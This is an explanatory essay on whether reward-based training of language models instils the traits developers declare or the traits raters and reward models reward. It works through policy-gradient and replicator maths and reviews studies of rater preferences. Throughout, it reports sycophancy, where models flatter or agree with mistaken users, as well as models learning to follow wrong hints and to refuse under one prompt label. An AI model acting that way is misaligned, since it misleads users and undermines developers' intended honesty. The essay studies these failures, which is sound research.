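# Whether reward-based training selects for the traits raters reward or the traits developers declare

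## What does it mean that training selects for what is rewarded?

Several companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, publish documents describing how they want the models to behave, such as being honest and admitting uncertainty. They also train the models with scores, which come from people comparing responses, another model judging them, or a program checking the answers. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scores may favour different behaviour from the documents, and the finished model might then behave as the documents describe, as the scores reward, or in neither way.

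Suppose a developer declares that its model should be honest. It hires people to compare pairs of responses, and they tend, without much noticing it, to prefer the response that agrees with the user, which is sometimes the less accurate one. After enough training on these comparisons, the model agrees with users more than the developer wanted, including when they are wrong. This is called sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The example is simplified, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, although the company's guidelines discourage sycophancy.

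A trait here is a stable tendency in a model's behaviour across many situations. A declared trait is one that the developer says, in a published or internal document, the model should have. A rewarded trait is one that raises a response's score in training, whether or not anyone intended it to. In the example, the developer declares honesty and the raters reward agreement. If training selects for what is rewarded, the model ends up with a tendency to agree rather than with honesty.

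The idea is older than language models. Steven Kerr, a management scholar, published *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* in 1975 and updated it twenty years later (Kerr, 1995). He thought hardly anyone would dispute that most organisms try to find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or at least pretend to, often to the near exclusion of everything else. His complaint was that organisations nevertheless keep rewarding the behaviour they want to discourage. In one of his examples, firms hope for candour and early warning of bad news, but reward people who report good news, true or not, and who agree with the boss, right or wrong. This is very close to the chatbot that agrees too much. Kerr advised managers to begin by finding out which behaviour they currently reward, and he expected most of them to be surprised.

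Economists study a similar difficulty, the principal–agent problem, in which someone delegates a task to a person with interests of their own. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applied that problem to AI and concluded that developers should routinely expect misspecified rewards. Training "selects" in the sense that it changes the model itself until high-scoring responses come out more often. The model doesn't need to know what is rewarded, whereas an employee in Kerr's setting finds out and acts on it.

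### How developers make a language model

Training begins with pretraining. A developer adjusts a network's parameters, a very large set of numerical values, so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model can continue almost any document in almost any style. It has no settled character as an assistant, but it does have tendencies learned from that text.

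Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model to imitate example answers to example requests. OpenAI describes its examples as ideal responses written by people or by existing models. Scores are first used in the following stage, reinforcement learning. The model, which the technical literature now calls the policy, writes responses to a prompt, and each response receives a score. The developer then updates the model's parameters to make higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely.

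That "something" is the grader, which can take several forms. One is a rater, a person who scores or compares responses. Raters are too slow to score everything a model writes during training, so developers usually collect a limited set of comparisons and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response the raters would prefer. The reward model then does the scoring. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers train a reward model because nobody knows how to write down the desired behaviour of a language model as a simple numerical function, whereas a game's rules define its score. It also describes how developers keep the policy close to a reference model while training it to score higher.

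An AI judge can take the raters' place, scoring responses against a written list of criteria, or rubric. For some tasks an automatic test is enough, such as checking whether code runs or a sum is correct. Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on these methods, writes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that developers use preferences when a question has no right answer, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. Many of the traits that developers declare are matters of preference in this sense. Honesty is partly a matter of preference and partly testable. A program can check whether a date is correct, but it is much harder to write one that checks whether an answer left the reader with a fair impression of how sure anyone can be.

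Commercial developers mix these sources. OpenAI says it considers, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour. A developer can therefore reward the traits it declares, and one that takes its own document seriously will try to. But it can only train on a proxy reward, a score used in place of the goal because it is easier to measure.

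### Where a declared trait can drop out

A declared trait reaches the finished model only if it is preserved through three steps: from the declaration to the grader's instructions, from those instructions to the scores, and from the scores to the trait the model acquires. Lambert summarizes the chain as "spec → data → behavior" and calls it an unaudited gap.

The traits developers declare are the best-documented part of the process. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Raters comparing two responses need narrower guidance. According to Lambert, the laboratory and the firm supplying the labour agree on detailed instructions for every task, which people outside the laboratory normally never see. A rare exception is the guidance OpenAI released in 2022 for InstructGPT, an early model trained to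 follow instructions, which included pages on how to rank responses for being helpful, truthful and harmless.

Much can be lost in this translation. Raters often answer a limited question. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that raters typically judge something specific to the context, such as how well a response follows the user's instructions, rather than whether the response is good all things considered. A rater could answer that question carefully without ever considering honesty. Rubrics for AI judges have a related weakness, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) attributes to ordinary language. Because ordinary language is ambiguous and leaves things out, a response can satisfy the wording of a criterion but defeat its purpose. For example, a long answer with little in it may score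 well for "completeness". A thumbs-up button in a chat window comes with no detailed guidance at all, so the developer's declaration has hardly any way of reaching the person who presses it.

Good instructions help only if raters' scores reflect them, and Lambert considers it an open question whether raters follow their instructions or their own values. Even a conscientious rater usually just chooses between two responses. The reward model must combine helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste into one number, along with any influence from the rater's culture and the interface design, so nobody can tell from that number how much honesty counted.

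The reward model may also have preferences that don't come from the raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) examined ten leading open-weight reward models using word lists validated by psychologists. Reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured "agency" (roughly, competence and getting things done), while those built on Google's Gemma favoured "communion" (warmth and connection to others). The difference remained when the comparisons and the fine-tuning procedure were identical, and it was traced to the underlying language models. Two reward models trained on judgments from the same raters, following the same instructions, can therefore reward somewhat different things.

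Even if the scores favour honest responses throughout, the model could still learn something else. Suppose that users who state an opinion in the training prompts are nearly always right. Agreeing with the user and telling the truth then earn the same score on nearly every prompt, so the scores alone don't determine which tendency the model learns. The difference shows only later, when a user is mistaken. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for the competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that it is usually described as a mismatch between what the system has learned to pursue and what people intended. They also doubt that a reward model fitted to judgements in one context will be much of a guide outside it.

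Developers can test whether a trait they declared appears in the trained model. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in which OpenAI acknowledges that the models in use do not yet fully reflect the document. Such tests compare the declared traits with the trained model's behavior, so a poor result for honesty would show that the trait had been lost, but not at which step. Developers need to know the step to choose a remedy, since clearer instructions will do little if the raters were ignoring the old ones. Outsiders cannot check whether a trained model reflects what the developer told its raters because, as Lambert observes, commercial RLHF is done in private.

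### A weak claim and a strong one

People who say that models become what training rewards can mean two quite different things.

The weak claim is that a developer's declaration affects a model's traits only through training. Publishing a document changes no parameters, so the declaration has to alter some part of the training process, such as the example answers, the instructions to raters, the rubric, the relative weight of different signals, or perhaps the pretraining text. A developer can also change how a finished model behaves without retraining it, by placing instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation, though it is debatable whether behaviour that lasts only as long as the prompt counts as a trait. Apart from that exception, the weak claim is hard to deny, but it cannot be used to predict which traits a particular model will have.

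The strong claim is that the model acquires exactly the traits its graders rewarded: every trait that raised the score, and no others. Flawed instructions or rater judgements don't count against this claim, since they cause the rewarded traits to differ from the declared ones. The claim would be false if the model failed to acquire a trait that raised its score, or acquired one that the scores don't explain.

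Kerr did not make such a strong claim about people. He allowed that some employees will care about doing their job well without a formal reward, and said that the organisation is then only a "fortunate bystander". *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) argues that later research on accounting and control wrongly came to treat measurement and reward as sufficient to obtain the behaviour an employer wants. The strong claim about AI makes the same assumption and adds that reward is necessary.

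### What would count as evidence

Crossing the two distinctions, declared or not and rewarded or not, gives four situations in which to test the strong claim.

| | Graders reward the trait | Graders do not reward the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Developer declares the trait | Support: the model acquires it, although the declaration would lead one to expect the same. Refutation: the model fails to acquire it. | Support: the model fails to acquire it. Refutation: the model acquires it anyway. |
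| Developer does not declare the trait | Support: the model acquires it although nobody asked for it. Refutation: the model fails to acquire it. | Support: the model acquires no such trait. Refutation: a new trait appears that neither the scores nor the document would have led anyone to expect. |

Cases where the declared trait differs from the rewarded one are the most informative. But developers may want a trait they haven't declared. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied to Kerr that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals. A developer could likewise declare candour while deliberately rewarding whatever keeps users content.

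The strong claim becomes unfalsifiable if the table is filled in by inferring what was rewarded from how the model behaves. An observer who sees a model flatter people, infers that the graders must have rewarded flattery, and then counts the model as a confirmation is reasoning in a circle. The evidence about reward has to come from the graders, not from the model they trained. For example, a grader can be given pairs of responses that differ in little besides flattery, to see which response scores higher.

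The comparison also needs a starting point. If a model was already honest after supervised fine-tuning, its honesty after reinforcement learning can't be credited to the scores. A declared trait that came from the example answers, with no help from any grader, would count against the strong claim but not the weak one, since imitating examples is also training. It also matters whether the graders ignored the trait or marked it down. If they ignored it, honesty that persists may just be left over from an earlier stage. It would be much harder to reconcile with the strong claim if it persisted despite lowering the model's scores throughout reinforcement learning.

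## How does a reward change a model's traits?

Each update in reinforcement learning makes responses that score above average more likely and the others less likely, so a score's effect depends on the other scores. For example, a response that scores 7 out of 10 becomes less likely if the other responses to the same prompt scored 8 or 9.

### One update in symbols

Let x be a prompt and y a response. The policy gives each response a probability, π(y | x), which depends on the model's parameters, θ. The grader gives the response a score, r(x, y). The aim is to raise the average score,

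J = E[r(x, y)]

where E means the average over the training prompts and over the responses the model would write to them. Nobody can compute that average over every possible response, so the software estimates it from a sample. The direction in which to move the parameters is called the policy gradient:

∇J = E[(r(x, y) − b) ∇log π(y | x)]

The symbol ∇ stands for a list of slopes, one per parameter, each showing how fast the quantity after it would change if that parameter rose slightly. So ∇log π(y | x) is the direction that makes response y more likely. The logarithm corrects for the sampling: common responses turn up more often, and taking the slope of the logarithm divides each response's slope by its probability. The number b is a baseline, usually the average score of the responses to the same prompt. If a response scored above b, the parameters move towards making it more likely,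 and if it scored below b, they move the other way. The whole update is then

θ ← θ + η∇J

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the size of the step.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that subtracting the baseline makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average direction. Common methods differ mostly in such details. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), popular for training models to reason, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides the result by the spread of the group's scores. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) stops pushing a probability further once an update has changed it by more than a set proportion.

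### How a trait spreads when nobody scores it

None of these formulas mentions traits. To bring one in, let s(x, y) equal 1 if a response shows the trait and 0 if it does not. The trait's frequency is T = E[s(x, y)]. It is an average over responses, just as J is, so it has a gradient of its own, ∇T. An update moves the parameters by η∇J, and for a small step the frequency changes by

ΔT ≈ η ∇T · ∇J

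The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the two lists of slopes entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive if the parameter changes that raise the score also, on balance, raise the trait. The approximation is "to first order", meaning it leaves out terms in η² and higher powers of η, which are tiny when the step is small.

Here, the grader affects the trait only through ∇J. Even if the grader has no criterion for the trait, the trait will spread if the gradients of J and T point in roughly similar directions. T and J don't have to cover the same prompts. Because a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, rewarding a style in one kind of conversation can increase that style in another. This is one possible explanation for the spread of creature words in OpenAI's models.

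The inner product is hard to picture for a network with billions of parameters. A simpler model helps. Suppose each response had its own adjustable number, so that making one response more likely affected the others only because probabilities must add up to one. Under a suitable version of the update, each probability then changes at the rate

dπ(y | x)/dt = π(y | x) (r(x, y) − r̄)

where r̄ is the current average score for that prompt and t adds up the step sizes so far. Biologists and game theorists call this the replicator equation. To find what happens to a trait, add up these changes over all the responses that show it. The sum is the average of s times r, minus the average of s times the average of r, which is the definition of their covariance:

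dT/dt = Cov(s, r)

For a trait that a response either shows or lacks, the covariance equals T(1 − T), where T is the share of responses that show the trait, multiplied by the average score of responses with the trait minus the average score of those without it. A trait therefore spreads when the responses that show it score better, for whatever reason. Its frequency doesn't change if no response shows it or if every response does. With many prompts, the covariance must be calculated within each prompt and then averaged, because the model's behavior doesn't affect which prompts it receives. If easy questions also invite more flattery, the high scores on those questions won't by themselves make flattery spread.

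The replicator equation is an idealisation. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, point out that it holds exactly for the "natural" gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) uses the equation for its simplicity, not as a literal description of standard updates. Ordinary gradient steps, even with one adjustable number per response, weight each response by its probability a second time. This gives common responses more influence, and in contrived cases a trait can move in the opposite direction to the one its covariance with the score predicts. Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that, with ordinary steps, if two behaviours earn the same top score, the one that was more common at the start pulls further ahead, whereas under the replicator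 equation their ratio would stay fixed.

### The Price equation

George Price published an equation in 1970 for how the average value of a trait changes between generations. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) lists some of its later uses, which run from the evolution of cooperation to the selection of music loops. In the notation of *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026), it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[w Δz]/w̄

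Here z is the trait, w is an organism's fitness (roughly, its number of offspring), and a bar marks an average. The covariance term is selection, which raises the average of the trait if organisms with more of it leave more offspring. The other term, transmission, covers differences between parents and their offspring, such as those from mutation.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for language models. Their population consists of the responses a model might write, and the place of offspring goes to ω, the ratio of a response's probability after an update to its probability before. The average of ω is exactly one. Transmission drops out for any trait that one can read off the text, since a flattering response stays flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. What remains is

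ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

This equation resembles the earlier result, with ω in place of the score. It is exact for any network and any training method, but nobody can compute ω until the update has happened. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe their equation as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them, and *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* makes the same reservation about the Price equation generally. To predict from the scores alone which traits will spread, we have to use the covariance with r and accept the idealisation that comes with it.

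The researchers use the term "trait hitchhiking" for the spread or decline of a trait that the reward does not target, and they produced it in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The model answered arithmetic questions with four options. In some runs the training prompts had no hints. In the others, each prompt included a user's hint naming one option, and the hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the time, depending on the run. A correct answer earned one point and any other answer earned nothing, whether or not it matched the hint. The researchers then tested every model on 512 other questions with wrong hints, to see whether changing the hint changed the answer. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. In the remaining runs, the hint had almost no effect by the end of training. The sum of the covariances over 100 updates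 was within 0.033 of the measured change in the hint's influence, on a scale from 0 (no influence) to 1 (the model always copies the hint).

With four options, a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than guessing, while one that is right half the time is twice as good. So copying became more common where it earned more reward than guessing. A larger model that can already do the sums would gain less from copying, and the experiment doesn't show how much it would learn to copy.

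In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems and tracked 15 patterns in its internal activity. Patterns that initially accompanied correct answers generally grew stronger, and those that accompanied wrong answers generally weakened. Both kinds levelled off after three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving. A pattern's initial correlation with correct answers predicted the direction of its change fairly well but the size poorly.

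### What holds the change back

Left to run, the replicator equation has a dull ending. Every response that scores below the maximum dies out. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward, since maximising the average score leaves no reason to keep any response but the best. Developers have often prevented it by penalising the policy for moving away from the starting model, π₀. The quantity they maximise becomes

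E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. The number β sets how many points the score must rise to justify a given increase in KL.

This problem has an exact solution. The best policy, π′, is

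π′(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where exp is the exponential function and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof: the quantity to maximise equals a constant minus β times the divergence between π and π′, so it is largest when the two are the same. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. The starting model plays the part of the prior belief and the score the part of the evidence.

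Each extra point in a response's score multiplies its odds relative to another response by exp(1/β). The larger β is, the less influence the scores have and the closer the model stays to its starting point. Responses with equal scores keep their original odds relative to each other.

Many recipes for training reasoning models now leave the penalty out, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but the formula is still useful because it can also describe the effect of stopping training early. Under the replicator equation, a response's probability after time t is proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)t), so stopping at t = 1/β gives exactly the penalised optimum. The match is only rough in real networks, but *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a certain distance.

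### An example with numbers

Suppose that 60% of a model's answers to a prompt are accurate and that, independently, 30% flatter the user. The grader gives one point for accuracy and one for flattery, and β is 0.5. One point multiplies an answer's weight by exp(2), or about 7.4, and two points multiply it by exp(4), or about 54.6.

| Kind of answer | Points | Share before training | Weight multiplied by | Share after training |
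|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and flattering | 2 | 18% | 54.6 | 69.7% |
| Accurate, not flattering | 1 | 42% | 7.4 | 22.0% |
| Inaccurate but flattering | 1 | 12% | 7.4 | 6.3% |
| Neither | 0 | 28% | 1 | 2.0% |

Accuracy rises from 60% to about 92%, and flattery from 30% to about 76%. Answers that are accurate without being flattering, probably the kind a developer who declares honesty has in mind, fall from 42% to 22%, and a developer who measured only accuracy would miss this decline. These answers earn one point each, which is above the starting average of 0.9, but the average soon passes one point and their share then shrinks.

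If responses earned a point only for accuracy, accuracy would still reach 92% and flattery would stay at 30%. Flattery is independent of accuracy here, so its covariance with the score would be zero.

Training can also spread a trait the grader never scores, such as a confident tone. In this example, the tone appears in 80% of accurate answers and 50% of inaccurate ones, whether or not they flatter. Before training, 68% of all answers sound confident (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5). Afterwards about 77.5% do, only because more of the answers are accurate. At the start of training, the covariance with the score is 0.24 for accuracy, 0.21 for flattery and 0.072 for confidence, so confidence spreads more slowly than the other two.

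Training also could not raise confidence above 80%, its rate among accurate answers. With β at 0.25, accuracy would reach about 99% and flattery 96%, but confidence only 79.6%. The 80% limit depends on treating each response separately. A real network might learn from the same scores to sound confident in general, and its confidence rate could then exceed 80%.

The confident tone is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that a model acquires exactly the traits its graders reward. A grader would give the same score to two answers that differ only in tone, so by that test confidence isn't a rewarded trait, yet it still spreads. Predicting this requires knowing both the scores and which traits tend to occur together in the starting model's answers.

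### Where a declaration can enter

The formula has no separate term for what the developer has declared, so a declaration can affect the trained model only by changing the score r, the starting model π₀ or the prompt x.

Developers can intervene most directly by changing the score. A developer that has declared against flattery can subtract points for it, as Soubki and colleagues also suggest for unwanted traits in general. In the example, deducting one point would cancel the reward for flattery and leave it at 30%, while deducting two would reduce it to about 5%. This only works if the grader can recognise flattery, which it may do no better than the raters who liked it.

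Supervised fine-tuning on example answers changes the starting model instead. Suppose the examples cut flattery from 30% to 5% before reinforcement learning begins, but flattery still earns its point. Training then multiplies the odds of flattery by 7.4 as before, which raises it to about 28%. Flattery would otherwise have reached 76%, so the declaration does affect the finished model. But reinforcement learning still increases flattery, and a smaller β or a longer run would undo more of the benefit.

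A developer can also include the declaration in the prompts, for example as an instruction to be candid. The instruction changes the probabilities the model initially gives to responses, and training on the scores then adjusts those probabilities. Whether the model's learning under the instruction carries over to prompts without it depends on the parameters the two cases share. The simplified formula treats each prompt separately, so it can't show whether this happens.

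### Behaviour the model never tries

Training scores only the responses the model writes. The policy gradient estimate is an average over sampled responses, so a response that is never sampled adds nothing to it, however well it would have scored. In the formulas, a response that starts with probability zero stays at zero, because the update multiplies that probability by a number. *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves the corresponding fact for the replicator equation.

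Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability has much the same effect in training. Each of the arithmetic runs described above sampled 12,800 responses, so a kind of response with a probability of one in a million would have had about a 1.3% chance of appearing even once. The penalised optimum can therefore be badly misleading about what a run will learn. If that rare response earned one point, everything else earned nothing and β were 0.05, the best policy would produce it more than 99% of the time, but a run that never sampled it could not reach that policy.

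Training therefore needs variety in what the model tries, which researchers call exploration. If every response in a group receives the same score, GRPO makes no change for that prompt. A developer might declare that its model should volunteer corrections to its own earlier answers, and instruct raters to reward this generously. If the model never does it, raters have nothing to reward. What the starting model can already do therefore limits what a reward can bring out, though example answers can supply the first instances. The limit isn't absolute, because responses share parameters. Reinforcing one response can make similar ones more likely, including some the model has never produced, which may then appear in later samples.

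Barzdukas and colleagues built a starting model where this can be observed. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered correctly when the prompt was labeled A and refused when it was labeled B. "Bob" did the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model began its responses as Alice or as Bob about equally often. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning only on prompts labeled A, rewarding correct answers without scoring which name the model used.

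The model came to introduce itself as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B, although the questions were the same. Training under label B instead favoured Bob, with the opposite result. No grader rewarded the name or refusing under the other label. Both became more common because fine-tuning had tied them to correct answers. The researchers say that their setup is artificial and may not resemble failures that arise naturally. It still shows that the scores can select among combinations of traits formed in an earlier stage of training, and that a good result on the training prompts may reveal little about the other traits in the combination.

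### How far this resembles evolution

The Price equation applies to both biological selection and reward-based training. In biology, too, traits can spread because they are correlated with a trait under selection. From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations they also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki and colleagues compare this with reinforcement learning. Breeding is a closer comparison than natural selection because a developer, like Belyaev, chooses what to favour.

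Evolution and reinforcement learning share an equation, but the processes differ a good deal. Evolution acts on many organisms, which reproduce and die. Reinforcement learning usually changes a single model, and the "population" is only the set of responses it might give, all of which depend on the same parameters. Mutations arise regardless of whether they will help, whereas policy-gradient updates are calculated to make high-scoring responses more likely. Chance still plays a part because the updates are calculated from a sample of responses. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) analyses simple choices between a few actions and finds that sampled natural-gradient updates behave like replicator selection with random noise and a smaller, mutation-like term added. Evolution also built up its variety over millions of years, while a language model begins reinforcement learning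 with habits it has picked up from human writing.

These differences matter because some writers draw much larger conclusions from evolution. In an influential essay, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that natural selection optimised humans only for passing on their genes, yet humans don't pursue that goal. He expected AI training to go wrong in the same way, with systems failing to pursue the target they were optimised for, even a simple and exact one.

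Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who also argues that trained models don't seek reward, objected in *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities* that this argument draws strong inferences from a loose analogy to evolution. He argued that a closer source of evidence is how each person's values develop during life under the influence of the brain's reward circuitry. As far as he can tell, that process, like AI training, consists of many small local updates, through reinforcement and through learning to predict. Brains differ from AI systems too, but Turner held that evolution differs even more in nearly every such respect.

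His objection doesn't affect the covariance result, which follows from the update rule and doesn't depend on a comparison with evolution. It does count against inferring a shared outcome from the shared equation, because the equation doesn't specify which traits go with high scores, and those could be quite different for foxes, people and chatbots. Turner also thinks human values depart from what people's reward circuitry reinforces, and that this has happened billions of times, in slightly different conditions each time. A commenter on his post doubted that the reward circuitry explains so much, and put more weight on values that people build together and absorb through language. If that is right, the human comparison suggests that the starting model matters, because it has learned from a great deal of that language before any grader scores it.

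## What do raters and reward models reward?

A trait spreads in training when responses that show it score better than others, so predicting a model's traits requires knowing what scores well. Raters usually record only which of two responses is better, not why. To infer what they reward, researchers describe each response by a list of features, such as politeness or length, and then use regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, to find which features predict the raters' choices. This method doesn't use the trained model's behaviour, so it avoids the circularity of inferring rewards from the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

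### Working backwards from the choices

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used this method to study whether raters encourage sycophancy. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had collected from crowd workers. Claude 2, an Anthropic model, suggested features, and the researchers merged similar ones into a list of 24. These included being truthful, polite, concise or authoritative, and agreeing with beliefs the user had stated or implied. For each pair, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 which response showed each feature more, allowing for ties. They checked the labels by hand and got similar results when Claude 2 did the labelling.

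Each feature then becomes a number, φ, which is 1 if the first response shows the feature more, −1 if the second does, and 0 for a tie. The regression predicts the rater's choice as

P(first response preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₄φ₂₄)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%. Each α is a weight showing how much its feature matters when the other features are equal. The researchers assumed beforehand that each weight was probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, so only the data could make a feature look important.

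No single feature mattered much. The most influential ones each raised a response's chance of winning by about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. The weights add together, so a response that was ahead on three such features would win about 67% of the time. Together, the features correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%.

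Agreeing with the user was consistently among the best predictors of the raters' choices, though in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone predicted them better. Other things being equal, the raters also chose truthful responses more often. They therefore rewarded both agreement and truthfulness, but the regression doesn't show which they would prefer when a user is mistaken.

Sharma and colleagues warned that when two features usually occur together, a regression can't show which one the raters cared about and may divide the weight between them almost arbitrarily. This affected the two features they most wanted to study, agreement with stated beliefs and agreement with implied ones, so they reported only the combined effect. They also repeated the analysis on six subsets of the data, and again with features left out. The weights changed somewhat, but the overall pattern held.

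A feature's weight describes its effect on the score when all other features are equal, but training doesn't hold them equal. If accurate answers score higher and tend to be longer, training can make answers longer even if length has a weight near zero, as with the confident tone in the earlier example. A trait's covariance with the score is therefore a better guide than its weight to whether the trait will spread.

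### Finding features nobody thought to list

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) derives features from the data instead of using a list written in advance, which can only confirm or rule out what researchers already suspected. The researchers converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's in each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each difference as a combination of a few recurring patterns. Each dataset yielded 32 patterns, of which about four were active in a typical pair. A language model looked at pairs in which a pattern was strong and described it in words, such as "uses emojis", and the researchers discarded descriptions that failed to match the pattern on new examples. They then regressed the raters' choices on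 each pattern, holding length constant.

The patterns captured about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. Some raters in one dataset had explained their choices in writing, which allowed an independent check. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one pattern active in the pair the rater had judged, compared with 33% for patterns picked at random from the inactive ones. Movva and colleagues don't claim that the patterns caused the choices, since a model can learn a feature whether or not it was the rater's reason.

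Inverse constitutional AI, an earlier method, has the same aim. It has a language model propose written principles that would explain a set of choices, which reverses the usual practice of writing principles first and judging by them. The recovered principles could then be compared with the developer's declaration. In tests by Movva and colleagues, the autoencoder found more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as inverse constitutional AI, and some important ones that the earlier method had missed.

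*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) extracted features from a reward model and sorted them by whether they rose or fell with human preference. Two of the features that rose responded to structured, analytical text, such as calculations and programming, and to ethical considerations, such as privacy and respect, respectively.

### Different raters, different rewards

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets and found that raters reward different things in different datasets. The table shows some of the patterns from five of them, and how many percentage points each pattern changes a response's chance of winning when length is held constant.

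| Source of the comparisons | Traits that won or lost votes |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowd workers | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions, +7. Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer, −14. Going along with violent or illegal requests, −14. |
| LMArena, a website where visitors vote between models | Headings, lists and bold type, +19. Refusing a request, −31. |
| PRISM, conversations that often concern contentious topics | A neutral, formal tone, +9. Definitive opinions, −8. Declining to give any opinion on a controversial topic, −14. |
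| Community Alignment, conversations about values | Practical steps instead of abstract advice, +17. Emphasis on sustainability, −34. |
| Votes on Reddit, a discussion site | Anecdotes and encouragement instead of guidance, +10. A definitive, unqualified answer, +8. |

Some preferences were common to all the datasets, notably for direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting. Others reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes won votes on Reddit and LMArena but lost them in HH-RLHF. Reddit users favoured responses that took a critical stance and emphasised harms, which is close to the opposite of sycophancy, while raters in Community Alignment marked such responses down. Developers often combine several preference datasets to train one reward model, and Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may then cancel out or influence the model in unexpected ways. Anyone testing the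 strong claim therefore has to define "the rewarded trait" in terms of a particular mixture of comparisons.

The datasets also differ in what they could reward, since raters can only express a preference about something that varies between the responses they compare. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. But PRISM's responses came from 21 language models, while Community Alignment's came from one model asked for four answers reflecting diverse values. The PRISM responses differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage, while the Community Alignment responses differed mainly in what they recommended.

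The 34-point drop for sustainability probably reflects raters' dislike of irrelevance rather than hostility to environmental concerns. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found responses that brought up sustainability where it had nothing to do with the question, and three-quarters of the raters placed themselves at the political centre or left. A reward model trained on the raters' choices might still learn to penalise sustainability itself, including in answers to people who had asked about it.

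Accuracy is largely missing from this analysis. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers because correctness might dominate the raters' choices on those questions and embeddings probably don't record it.

### Traits that were intended and traits that came along

Comparing declared with rewarded traits requires knowing which traits the data was meant to teach. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes target features, which training should instil, from spoiler features, which a reward model picks up inadvertently. It examines all 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic collected to make models helpful and harmless. It treats those two traits as targets and 17 other features, including eloquence and positive sentiment, as spoilers. GPT-4 Turbo recorded whether each response had each of the 19 features.

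The researchers then scored the responses with two versions of a small open reward model from OpenAssistant. Developers had trained the earlier version on three other datasets, mostly about tasks such as summarising, and the later version on those plus HH-RLHF, so any difference between the two should mostly reflect what HH-RLHF added. For each version, the researchers regressed the score on the features, with a separate baseline for every prompt so that they compared only responses to the same request. They call the resulting weight a feature's imprint, the number of points the score rises when a response has the feature and everything else is equal.

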